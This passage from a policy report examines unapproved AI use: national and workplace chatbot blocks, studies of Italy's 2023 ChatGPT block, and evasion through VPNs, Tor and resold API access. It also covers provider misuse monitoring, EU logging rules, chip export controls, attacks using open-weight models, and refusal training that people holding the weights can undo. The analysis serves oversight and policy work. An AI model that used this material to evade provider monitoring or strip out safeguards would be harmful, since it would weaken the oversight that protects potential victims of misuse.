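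Fürstenau and colleagues also found that trust could make a system easier to replace. At one IT services firm, an employee had built a planning database whose chaotic structure caused serious errors. The firm replaced it without treating the employee as an offender. The employee helped introduce the new system and contributed knowledge nobody else had. In most of the other cases, the department and the IT unit distrusted each other, and several departments kept their systems partly for that reason.

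The researchers could include only systems that people were willing to talk about, and they interviewed just one person about most of them. People may be more willing to discuss a tool that the company kept or replaced sensibly than one that ended in a dismissal. Most of the interviews took place in 2015 and 2016, long before employees could ask an AI agent to build software.

The comparison with AI works best for things employees have built, such as scripts and document-search systems, which an organisation can test, repair and take over. A private chatbot account offers much less to take over, but the employer can still find out which tasks people use it for and look for an approved tool that handles them. If managers shut down every unapproved tool as soon as they hear of it, employees who have built others have little reason to mention them.

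## What happened when governments and providers blocked access

A national block is easier to evaluate than a company's ban, because researchers can compare people behind the block with similar people in neighbouring countries. Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and studies of that month disagree about the effect on programmers' output. They suggest that some Italians looked for ways around the block while others used AI less. Scientists in China used ChatGPT even though OpenAI did not offer it there, but nobody knows how much more they would have used it with legal access.

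### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline for four days after finding a fault that had let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, concluded that OpenAI had broken privacy law. According to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), on 30 March the Garante ordered a temporary limit on processing Italians' personal data, with a possible fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide sales. The next day OpenAI blocked internet addresses in Italy. It restored access on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

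The Garante's order applied to OpenAI, not its users, so an Italian who still reached ChatGPT risked much less than an employee who defies a ban. The block worked by location. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a connection through a server elsewhere, so an Italian using one could appear to be in France. OpenAI would receive that person's prompts but attribute them to the wrong country, and the Garante could not count such users.

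Italians had few free substitutes. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, kept working, but it cost money. Google's chatbot Bard did not launch in the European Union until July.

### The first study of programmers

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed 8,193 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They used a *difference-in-differences* design, which subtracts the change in the comparison countries from the change in Italy:

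Effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before)

If the share of active users rose from 20% to 22% in Italy but from 20% to 25% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be minus three percentage points. The method assumes that Italy would have followed the same trend as the other countries without the block.

The paper's main finding is that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the block. Output here means releases, or finished versions of a program that others can download. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of about 2.4%. That group included roughly 960 Italians, so the fall amounts to about 23 fewer releases over the two days.

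Broader measures of coding activity showed no significant change, and neither did users without an organisation. The fall in releases had disappeared by the next three working days. Of the 16 estimates of the block's effect in the paper's main table, only the initial fall in releases is significant at the 5% level. With that many tests, chance alone would produce nearly one such result on average.

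Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that Italians were getting around the block. They used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without it, a technique called synthetic control. Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above the estimate on the first working day and averaged 21 points above it over the week. These points are on Google's relative scale of search interest and are not percentages of all searches.

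Searches show that people looked for ways around the block, but not that they found any. For more direct evidence of what people did, the paper also measured use of Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address. Some of Tor's entry points, called bridges, are unlisted and therefore harder to block. The number of Italians using bridges rose by about 9% over the week, while use of the ordinary entry points hardly changed. But few people use Tor, and the data do not show which sites they visited.

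### Larger samples, conflicting answers

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 GitHub users and added Spain to the comparison. They compared the four working days before the block with the four after, recording whether each user did any productive work on GitHub each day. Overall, the block had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of output, although Italians resolved slightly fewer reported problems.

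Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became about 8% to 9% more likely to do productive work on a given day. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these users proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they could not easily spot. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They accept that ChatGPT might instead have distracted people.

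The later paper still reports the evidence of bypassing, in an appendix and with the same estimates, but calls it "tentative" and adds no new evidence for it. The first paper also attributed the fall in output to the time people spent getting around the block, but the later paper finds no overall fall.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 GitHub users for four months and counted new projects, saved changes to code and proposals to change a project. During the block, the total for Italian users fell by 6.4% relative to France and Portugal. It fell by about 15% among the newest quarter of users and did not change significantly among more experienced users.

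| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,193 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period for the main result | Two working days before and two after | Four working days before and four after | Eight weeks before, the four-week block, four weeks after |
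| Measure | Any release that day | Any productive work that day | Number of code contributions |
| Overall result | About −50%, only for users with an organisation | No significant change | −6.4% |
| Newer users | No significant change | About 8% to 9% more likely to work | About −15% |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier paper's short window, since software projects take weeks. But their own results were similar when they restricted the data to the first week of the block, so the length of the window cannot be the whole explanation. The two teams also defined beginners differently and used different baselines. A count can fall while the yes-or-no measure rises if more people do a little work and fewer do a lot.

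The restriction to one week was meant to account for VPN use, on the assumption that few people would have started using VPNs so soon. But search interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day, which casts doubt on that assumption. If many Italians in the sample kept using ChatGPT, the effect on those who lost access must have been larger than 6.4%.

Bonabi and colleagues also checked whether programmers had switched to Copilot. Contributions fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in the others. Switching could explain the smaller drop in supported languages, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

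If the fall in output is real, many programmers did not find an adequate replacement for ChatGPT that month. The evidence that the block reduced AI use is indirect, because GitHub does not record who used ChatGPT.

### Firms and financial analysts

In their working paper, Bertomeu and colleagues looked at share prices instead. During the block, shares in Italian firms where ChatGPT could do more of the work underperformed by around 9%, compared with less exposed firms and with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Newer and smaller firms did 6.8% to 7.1% worse than larger, more established ones, according to *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023), a summary from Bertomeu's university.

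Share prices are a poor guide to how much AI a firm's staff used. Expert.AI's shares fell about 8% when the news broke, but the company sold a product that incorporated GPT, so investors had reason to worry about its business even if its own staff had not lost access to a chatbot. The exposed firms' shares also did not recover notably in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Lost productivity should have ended with the block, but fear of further regulation could easily have lasted longer.

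The published version of the research, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), contains much better evidence on use. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used software to detect AI-generated text in financial analysts' reports. During the block, analysts in Italy used AI less and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same firms. The effects were stronger among those whose earlier reports had looked more like AI writing. Because the analysts covered the same firms, news about a firm is unlikely to explain the difference.

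This comes closer than any of the GitHub studies to measuring a fall in AI use after a block. It can also capture use that company logs miss, because a paragraph written with ChatGPT reads the same whether the analyst used an office computer or a private phone. If everyone had kept using ChatGPT on another device or through a VPN, the text should have changed little. But the detector can make mistakes, and it would miss an analyst who used ChatGPT to digest an annual report but wrote the forecast unaided.

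Workplace rules may explain why OpenAI's block in Italy affected analysts. Bertomeu and colleagues point out that listed companies often restrict their networks, so staff may not be able to use a VPN at work, while many open-source programmers work for themselves. Kreitmeir and Raschky similarly expect that people used bypass tools mainly on private devices and home networks.

### ChatGPT in scientific preprints

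OpenAI's restrictions in China, Russia and Iran have lasted far longer than the Italian block. Early users of ChatGPT needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) tested whether these restrictions kept scientists from using it. According to the paper's subtitle, ChatGPT "is used more for science in countries where it is prohibited".

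The study examined preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal has accepted them. The data included about 234,000 from the biology and medicine servers bioRxiv and medRxiv and 106,000 from arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science.

The method relies on ChatGPT's early overuse of words such as "delve" and "intricate". Bao and colleagues took thousands of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and used it to polish them. They then trained four standard text classifiers to tell the originals from the polished versions. Each classifier estimates the probability that a new abstract was polished, and the system flags the abstract if the average exceeds 50%.

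In tests on biology and medicine abstracts, the system missed 3.7% of the polished ones and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the others. On arXiv it missed 7.3% and wrongly flagged 3.9%. These tests used the same six types of request to ChatGPT as the training data, so real authors' requests could produce different error rates. The system also did well on 70 papers whose authors declared using AI, but these authors may have used it more heavily than most.

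By August 2023 the system flagged about 12.6% of all preprints. It flagged 22.29% of those from China and 11.07% of those from countries with legal access. After allowing for false alarms, about one Chinese preprint in five appeared to contain ChatGPT's wording. Baidu's Ernie Bot, China's first major chatbot, was open only to invited users until the end of August.

### Testing the title's claim

Bao and colleagues also estimated the difference while controlling for subject and month. They did this for the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT had no major public rival, and for the whole period to March 2024. The table shows the differences in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. A positive number means preprints from restricted countries had a higher flagged share.

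| Preprints compared | First ten weeks | Whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.0 (0.9) | +7.9 (0.7) |
| arXiv | −2.1 (1.3) | +2.2 (0.8) |
| Asian countries where English is not official | −0.7 (1.1) | +2.2 (0.8) |
| arXiv, classed by the last author's country | −2.9 (1.1) | +2.8 (0.7) |

The first three rows count a preprint as restricted only if all its authors worked in restricted countries, and none of their early differences is statistically significant. The last row classifies preprints by the location of the last author, usually the senior one, and shows significantly lower early use in restricted countries. Early use there was also significantly lower when preprints were classified by the first author's country (−2.5 points). Bao and colleagues put these results in an appendix and describe them as consistent with the main findings. That is true for the whole period,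 but the results for the first ten weeks fit better with a block that worked.

The early difference in flagged preprints is weak evidence that blocking access reduced ChatGPT use. Before ChatGPT existed, the detector already flagged 4.45% of arXiv preprints from countries with legal access and only 2.77% from restricted ones. That 1.7-point gap could account for more than half of the early difference. Also, so few scientists had started using ChatGPT in those ten weeks that the flagged shares were still close to the false-alarm rate, which left little to compare.

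The later difference is clear, but it is mostly between China and everyone else. China produced over 80% of the restricted countries' preprints on both groups of servers, so anything that sets Chinese scientists apart, such as stronger pressure to publish in English, could look like an effect of the restrictions. The third row compares restricted countries with places such as South Korea, where scientists should have a similar need for help with English. This comparison is fairer, but it assumes that demand is the same, and China still accounts for most of the restricted countries' preprints.

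A high level of use also gives little evidence of how much use a block prevented. Suppose a third of Chinese preprints would have contained ChatGPT's wording if access had been legal. The observed 22% would still be twice the level in countries with access, but the restriction would have prevented a third of potential use. Bao and colleagues say they found no evidence of this, but they cannot rule it out with their data.

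After August 2023, Chinese scientists could legally use Ernie Bot and other domestic models. A system trained to recognise ChatGPT may also flag text from chatbots with a similar style, so some of the use it detected in the last seven months may have been legal. Some authors may also have paid an editor abroad who used ChatGPT, rather than getting around the restriction themselves.

The study shows that the restrictions failed to keep ChatGPT out of Chinese science, but not that prohibition increases use or that it has no effect. The preprint concluded that restrictions had "proven ineffective" in science. The journal version has the same title but concludes only that they "appear ineffective", according to the abstract reproduced by Price (2025) in *Where There's a Will There's a Way*.

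Programming shows the reverse pattern. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions, which are small units of code. By December 2024, AI wrote an estimated 30.1% of the Python functions that American contributors added to GitHub, compared with 24.3% in Germany and 21.6% in India. The estimated shares in Russia (15.4%) and China (11.7%), the two restricted countries, were the lowest of the six countries studied.

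Restrictions are only one possible reason. Many Chinese programmers use Gitee, a domestic site, so those on GitHub may not be typical. The classifier might also recognise code from Chinese models less well. Daniotti and colleagues think sanctions do little to stop individuals from using AI but may matter more inside firms. The benefit also differs by task. A chatbot that writes fluent English is especially useful to a Chinese scientist with a paper to publish, but programmers use the same Python in every country.

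### Resold access

Bao and colleagues describe a market that emerged soon after ChatGPT's release, in which people in restricted countries could buy ready-made accounts or connect through an intermediary's server. Its size is hard to establish. In July 2024, more than a year and a half after the release, OpenAI tightened its block because it kept detecting API traffic from China. But traffic that a reseller routed through a permitted country would look like local use, so OpenAI may have detected only a small part of the total. The preprint figures suggest that workarounds were common in at least one profession, but they don't separate purchased accounts from VPNs.

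When a customer buys access through a reseller, the provider still receives the prompts but sees them under the reseller's account, and may not know who wrote them or in which country. The reseller can read the prompts and may keep them, and it isn't obliged to follow the provider's other safeguards. If several people share one account, their requests form a single history, which makes a pattern of misuse by one of them harder to spot. Suspending the account cuts off all of them, including any who did nothing harmful, and each can look for another seller. Cloud companies face a similar problem under export rules if a customer rents out advanced chips to someone else.

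A regional block can therefore leave a provider knowing less about the people it most wanted to exclude. Whether this is worse than no block depends on how many other people the block keeps out, which the provider also cannot count.

### DeepSeek on official devices

Bans on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek have a narrower purpose. They aim mainly to keep official data away from one company and do not try to stop officials from using AI. Australia's federal government banned DeepSeek from its systems and devices in February 2025, and other governments adopted similar rules around that time.

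Bans on DeepSeek alone should be easier to follow than a ban on all chatbots, because an official who cannot open DeepSeek can often do the same task with an approved tool such as Copilot, with little loss of time or quality. Much of the blocked use should therefore move to a channel with better records. However, there appears to be no published count of DeepSeek use among officials before and after a ban.

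A ban on the DeepSeek app also does not settle whether staff may use the model. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an American or Australian company can run the model on its own servers without sending anything to China. An agency worried only about where its data goes might accept that arrangement, while one that distrusts the model's answers would not. If a rule names only "DeepSeek", staff have to guess whether it covers the model or just the app.

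### Small obstacles and casual users

According to Bao and colleagues' summary of research on digital piracy, bans are unlikely to eliminate piracy but may make it difficult enough to discourage casual users. Scientists who need to publish in English are not casual users of ChatGPT, so their persistence is weak evidence of how occasional users would respond to a ban.

Hotel reviews provide a rough test of how more casual writers responded to a block. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, Gu and Spann (2025) compared TripAdvisor reviews of Italian hotels with reviews of German and French ones around the time Italy blocked ChatGPT. Their results suggest that access to ChatGPT increases the number of reviews people write on desktop devices. If so, some people wrote no reviews because of the block. The comparison is imprecise because many guests at Italian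 hotels live abroad, where ChatGPT still worked.

Studies of internet censorship in China suggest that habit matters as well. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a field experiment by Chen and Yang, who gave Chinese internet users access to tools to bypass censorship. Access alone did not increase their demand for less censored information, but it had an effect when the researchers also encouraged people to use the tools. Hobbs and Roberts found that people turned to such tools when China suddenly blocked Instagram. Those users had just lost something they already enjoyed, whereas many people in the experiment had perhaps never missed the censored information.

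Italy's block resembled the Instagram case because it came suddenly, after people had been using ChatGPT for months. Most workplace bans now also resemble it, since employees have had years to get used to chatbots. The one Australian operator that reported no shadow AI was an exception because it had blocked public tools early.

National blocks are harder to avoid than workplace bans. OpenAI's block covered every Italian phone and home computer, so avoiding it took some effort wherever a person was, whereas an employee can avoid a company's ban by using a personal phone. The drop in AI use among Italian analysts may therefore be larger than an employer could expect from blocking chatbots on its own network.

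An employer could estimate displacement using the method from the study of analysts, comparing the wording of staff reports before and after a ban, with a department or subsidiary that had no ban as a control. It would need a detector trained on current models and its own documents, since Bao and colleagues found that two commercial detectors missed most of the AI-assisted papers in their set of 70. The results would be more reliable for a whole department than for one employee, whose natural style might resemble a chatbot's.

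## Rules that depend on records of AI use

Regulators and AI companies have many of the same blind spots as employers, because several of their main controls work only where someone keeps a record of AI use. The EU's AI Act relies on logs and incident reports, providers search conversations for signs of misuse, and US export rules depend on what companies know about the customers who rent advanced chips. Without records, investigators may be unable to find out what went wrong after a mistake in a hospital or a law firm, and there may be nobody in a position to notice when someone uses AI for an attack.

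### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's most detailed duties concern *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to run a water supply. Providers must design these systems to record events automatically, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Organisations that use the systems, called *deployers*, must keep the logs "under their control" for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that providers have the same duty with the same limit.

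None of these duties apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moves the start date to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a private company buys a recruitment system in mid-2027 and the vendor never redesigns it, the logging rules may never apply to it.

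Even once the rules apply, they will leave much AI use unrecorded. Suppose a company has a compliant system for ranking applicants, but a recruiter pastes the applications into a private chatbot account instead. The approved system records nothing because nobody used it. The chatbot's provider has the conversation, but the logging duties may not apply to the provider because it didn't sell the chatbot for recruitment. The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses AI under their own authority, so it is also unclear whether the company counts as one when it didn't know about the chatbot. If the recruiter ran a model on a home computer, no company would have a log.

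Hidden AI use also disadvantages job applicants. Deployers must tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but a recruiter who hides their use of a chatbot from the company is unlikely to disclose it to applicants.

### Incident reports

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Providers must monitor their high-risk systems after selling them. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for providers' monitoring plans, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Separate rules require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

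All of this depends on somebody recognising that AI contributed to the harm. If a hospital letter gives the wrong dose of a drug and the doctor wrote it with an approved tool, the hospital can check the log and inform the provider. If the doctor used a chatbot on a private phone, the error looks like an ordinary slip, and the hospital may treat it as one. The provider then never learns that its model makes such errors. The developer of an open-weight model is usually in this position, because it hears about incidents only if users, researchers or journalists report them.

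Incomplete reporting can also make approved tools look worse than unapproved ones. Suppose approved and unapproved tools each cause ten errors in a year, but the hospital traces eight errors to approved tools and only one to unapproved tools. Approved tools would appear eight times as dangerous only because more of their errors were recorded.

### Misuse monitoring by providers

Providers search hosted conversations for misuse and suspend accounts, although the people they suspend can often continue elsewhere. This monitoring mostly follows the providers' own policies, but the law is beginning to influence it. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems intended to generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also bans general systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if the provider has not taken reasonable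 precautions.

How a provider distributes a system partly determines which measures against misuse are reasonable. The European Union suggests that providers that keep control of a system, for example by offering it through a website, could look for and report misuse. When people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given its release strategy, "such as open-source releases". The rule thus allows for the fact that a developer cannot correct copies it no longer controls. A developer that publishes its model's weights may also have fewer continuing duties than one that hosts the same model.

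### Customer checks for rented chips

When a customer runs an open-weight model on a rented cloud server, the cloud company has their name, a payment record and a bill for computing time, but it normally doesn't see the prompts. This leaves more of a record than running the model on a home computer, but much less than using a hosted chatbot.

The US government wants companies to use what they know about such customers to enforce its limits on chip exports. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the most advanced American chips could still rent them in other countries. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, introduced a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

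According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator that starts serving such customers after buying its chips may need a licence. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

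"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), counted across linked data centres. TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 chip has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of these chips. One server with eight H100s has enough memory for GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. The rule could therefore affect a company that trains models or serves many customers, but not an attacker who rents one server. It was never meant to catch individual attackers, and it does not cover customers from most countries.

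The knowledge condition weakens the rule even when customers are large. US export law counts being aware that something is highly probable as knowledge, so a seller can't escape the rule simply by not asking questions. But if a customer hides its Chinese parent company well, the seller may have no reason to suspect the connection.

An earlier rule on selling certain advanced chips to China and Macau relies on records that the buyers keep. One condition is that the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that the exporter must send BIS a description of these checks and a list of intended remote users in countries such as Belarus, China and Cuba. BIS therefore learns who the buyer expects to connect, but the actual users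 may be different.

The table summarises where each control gets its information.

| Control | Who holds the record | Routes that leave this record empty |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of high-risk systems in the EU | The deployer or provider, if it controls the logs | A private chatbot account or local model used for the same task |
| Serious incident reports | Whoever recognises the incident | Any use that nobody connects to the harm |
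| Providers' misuse monitoring | The company that hosts the model | A local model, or an open-weight model on a privately rented server |
| US rule on remote access to chips | The chip seller and the data centre operator | The user's own computer, rentals below the threshold, and customers who hide their parent company |

### Explaining an error in regulated work

In medicine, law and infrastructure, people often need to know how an error happened as well as who made it. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed managers at Australian infrastructure operators, and the managers described AI use as informal and short-lived, with little documentation. The researchers conclude that an operator may not be able to tell how staff produced a document, what data they used or who was responsible.

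The study found several ways this evidence goes missing. Staff had put engineering drawings and regulatory submissions into public tools. Technically skilled employees can set up local models or connect AI to internal data without the usual reviews, and the resulting systems may keep no audit trail. One manager said some administrators "can install anything".

It is also hard to establish afterwards whether anybody checked the AI's work. Asked about this, one manager replied, "Do they fully review it? ... they should". Another said that people may accept an answer because "that's what Copilot or ChatGPT said". Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot to summarise inspection reports, and the summary leaves out a cracked valve that fails two years later. Investigators couldn't tell from the summary alone whether the chatbot missed the crack, the engineer uploaded the wrong reports, or the engineer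 deleted the warning. Even an approved tool might not help if the operator had kept its logs for only six months.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no major incidents. Managers described the breaches they knew of as minor, and many organisations used the lack of visible harm to justify tolerating unapproved AI. That reasoning may be fair for leaks, which monitoring software sometimes detects, but it is less convincing for errors in documents, because an operator that doesn't know AI was involved would probably record the error as a human mistake.

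The 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca* shows how useful a chat history can be. A passenger sued an airline in federal court in New York, and the passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to write a brief. The airline's lawyers could not find some of the court decisions it cited, because they did not exist. Schwartz first told the court that ChatGPT had supplemented his research. After he handed over his exchanges with the chatbot and answered questions at a hearing, the judge concluded that ChatGPT had been the only source of his arguments. Schwartz, a colleague and their firm had to pay $5,000.

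If Schwartz had deleted the conversation, or had used a model that kept no history, the court would still have known that the decisions were invented, but it would have struggled much more to test his explanation. The error was also unusually easy to detect, because anyone with a legal database can check whether a decision exists, while an engineer's wrong assumption about water pressure may go unnoticed for years.

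*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Many serious failures happen because responsibilities are unclear or because the person who should supervise the system doesn't. A log could show that a doctor received a warning and clicked "accept" three seconds later, but not whether the doctor had read it. Recording more of these interactions would help investigators but would also mean closer surveillance of staff, which European privacy law restricts.

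### How a few users change the figures

Records that cover 95% of AI use give an employer a good picture of how its staff use AI. The same coverage may be much less useful to a provider or police force looking for deliberate misuse, because people who plan to do harm have a reason to use AI where it isn't recorded.

Suppose that 5% of ordinary use takes place where no provider can monitor it. The odds of an ordinary user choosing that route are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. If people who misuse AI have ten times those odds, theirs are 10 to 19. Out of every 29 such people, ten are unmonitored, which is about 34%. In general, if *p* is the unmonitored share of ordinary use and *k* is the number by which misusers' odds are higher:

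Unmonitored share of misuse = *kp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

The table shows how much the result depends on the two assumptions.

| Unmonitored share of ordinary use | Misusers have 3 times the odds | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% |
| 5% | 14% | 34% | 61% |
| 20% | 43% | 71% | 88% |

Nobody has measured either number, so these percentages only illustrate the problem. The multiplier could also be small, because a local model takes some skill to set up and is weaker than the best hosted ones, and many people who misuse AI may not expect anyone to notice.

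Counting people could also understate the danger. People who avoid monitoring are probably more careful and more capable than those who don't. If each person in the 34% did three times as much harm as each person in the other 66%, the 34% would cause about 61% of the harm.

It would still be a mistake to treat unmonitored use as suspicious. In a population of a million users, of whom 100 misuse AI, the 34% figure would put about 34 misusers among the roughly 50,000 people using unmonitored routes. About one in 1,500 unmonitored users would then be a misuser, compared with one in 14,000 monitored users. A police force that investigated everyone with a local model would almost always be investigating people who do not misuse AI.

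### What attackers use

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post of 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave advice on attacks by AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software originally written to test an organisation's defences. The NCSC linked the low cost of these attacks largely to how easily attackers could get such software and combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

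A provider may still notice the pattern of an attack made through resold access, but a privately run open-weight model has no provider to notice it. The phrase "open models" also includes models that a company hosts, and the NCSC did not say how many attackers used each route. Its assessment therefore shows that attackers use open-weight models, but not how much misuse goes unmonitored.

Attackers may choose these models because they are cheap, rather than to avoid monitoring. In AISI's simulated network attacks, a long run at the developers' advertised prices cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also less capable, but attackers may accept that because they could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

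The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The tools also make a lot of noise on a victim's network, so they are easy to detect, though the agency warned that this could change. Defenders can therefore catch many of these attacks without knowing which model the attacker used.

Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were finding far more vulnerabilities, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation. The two reports are compatible, because AI-assisted attacks could increase sharply and still be a small part of the total. The November rise may also partly reflect better recognition of AI in attacks.

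Skilled attackers seem to benefit most from AI. In July 2026 Lawfare, a website about law and national security, reported that open-weight models were speeding up expert users' work but could not yet run whole campaigns alone. It also described a hacker who used two hosted models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies.

### The case for monitoring

That hacker could have used an open-weight model but chose two that their providers could monitor. This supports the best argument for provider monitoring, which is that hosted models attract most users, including many who would be better off avoiding them. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. Ollama claims 8.9 million monthly users, including those of its hosted service. These figures don't measure how much each person uses AI, but the difference is so large that most use is very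 probably hosted.

The most capable models are also hosted, so anyone who wants the strongest help has to go through a provider. AISI has consistently found that closed models lead its hacking tests, with open-weight models some months behind. Monitoring can reduce harm even when it catches nobody, because people who avoid the provider have to accept a weaker model, buy or rent suitable hardware, or trust a reseller who can read their prompts.

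Usage monitoring does catch some people, including some who would be expected to be careful. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations, and had closed the group's accounts. The group had succeeded in a few cases. Monitoring is also one of the few ways to learn how attackers use AI, which helps providers and defenders prepare for attackers they can't see.

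Monitored use can still do a lot of damage, as in the case of the hacker with 14 victims. The details became known because OALABS, a research group, received a copy of files the hacker had left on a compromised computer. If providers detect only half of the misuse they can monitor, they would detect about 33% of all misuse in the example above. Raising the detection rate from 50% to 80% would increase this to about 52%, which is more than they would detect if every unmonitored user moved to a hosted service and the rate stayed at 50%.

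### Decisions about releasing weights

Some measures don't require anyone to see how people use AI. The earliest opportunity to act comes when a developer decides whether to publish a model's weights. The developer can test the model for dangerous abilities and keep it on its own servers if the results are worrying. It can also host the model for several months to see how people misuse it before deciding.

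Publication is irreversible, but the tests depend on the testers' methods, and users may later find abilities that the developer missed or add them through further training and better tools. Each developer also decides only for itself. If a similar model is already public, withholding another achieves little, and if a competitor abroad publishes one next month, withholding delays access by a month. Withholding weights also means that hospitals and researchers lose a model they could have run privately and examined in detail, and everyone else has to rely on a provider.

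Governments could make this decision for developers, but the United States has moved the other way. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removed the export classification for model weights. The government had created the classification in a January 2025 rule and announced four months later that it would not enforce that rule. The original classification did not cover published weights, so it would not have kept an open-weight model off the internet.

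### Safeguards inside the model

A developer can also try to publish a model that is less useful for harm. Refusal training is the usual method, but people with the weights can often undo it easily. Removing dangerous material from the training data may be harder to undo, because the model never learns it. Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, and their colleagues tested this in 2025 by filtering out texts relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models still performed poorly on the subject after further training on 300 million tokens of related text. But they could use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, so an agent that can search for documents might find what the model never learned.

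Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge is narrow and few people need it. It is much harder to use against hacking, because attackers and defenders need nearly the same skills. A model that could not find security flaws would be little help to a programmer who wants to fix them.

The EU's new ban on abusive images gives developers a legal reason to build safeguards into their models. The EU lists data cleaning and refusal training among the possible measures, along with filters and abuse detection, which only a host can apply reliably. Providers must consider foreseeable ways around their safeguards, but only those that need no "significant technical modification". A person who retrains the model at home could therefore defeat a safeguard that met the legal standard. If that person shares the retrained model, others can download it without any skill.

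### Liability for harm

If a surveyor's negligent report leads a family to buy an unsafe house, the surveyor may have to pay compensation whether the mistake came from a chatbot or carelessness. Such liability gives professionals and their employers a reason to check AI output, even if nobody monitors them. It also leaves them free to choose their precautions, which should suit a small firm better than a long list of required controls.

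Suing an AI company is harder, since a claimant usually has to show that its product was defective and caused the harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes this somewhat easier for products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective. This helps only if the evidence exists and the claimant knows which company to sue. A patient harmed by a doctor's secret use of AI might not know which model the doctor used, or even that the doctor used one. The directive also exempts free open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

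Liability works even less well for deliberate misuse, because attackers are often anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. Holding the developer of an open-weight model liable instead would give it a strong reason to be careful, but courts would have to decide how responsible it is for what strangers do with a modified copy. The damages from a very large disaster could also exceed everything the developer owns, so liability would deter it less than it should.

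### Offences of possession

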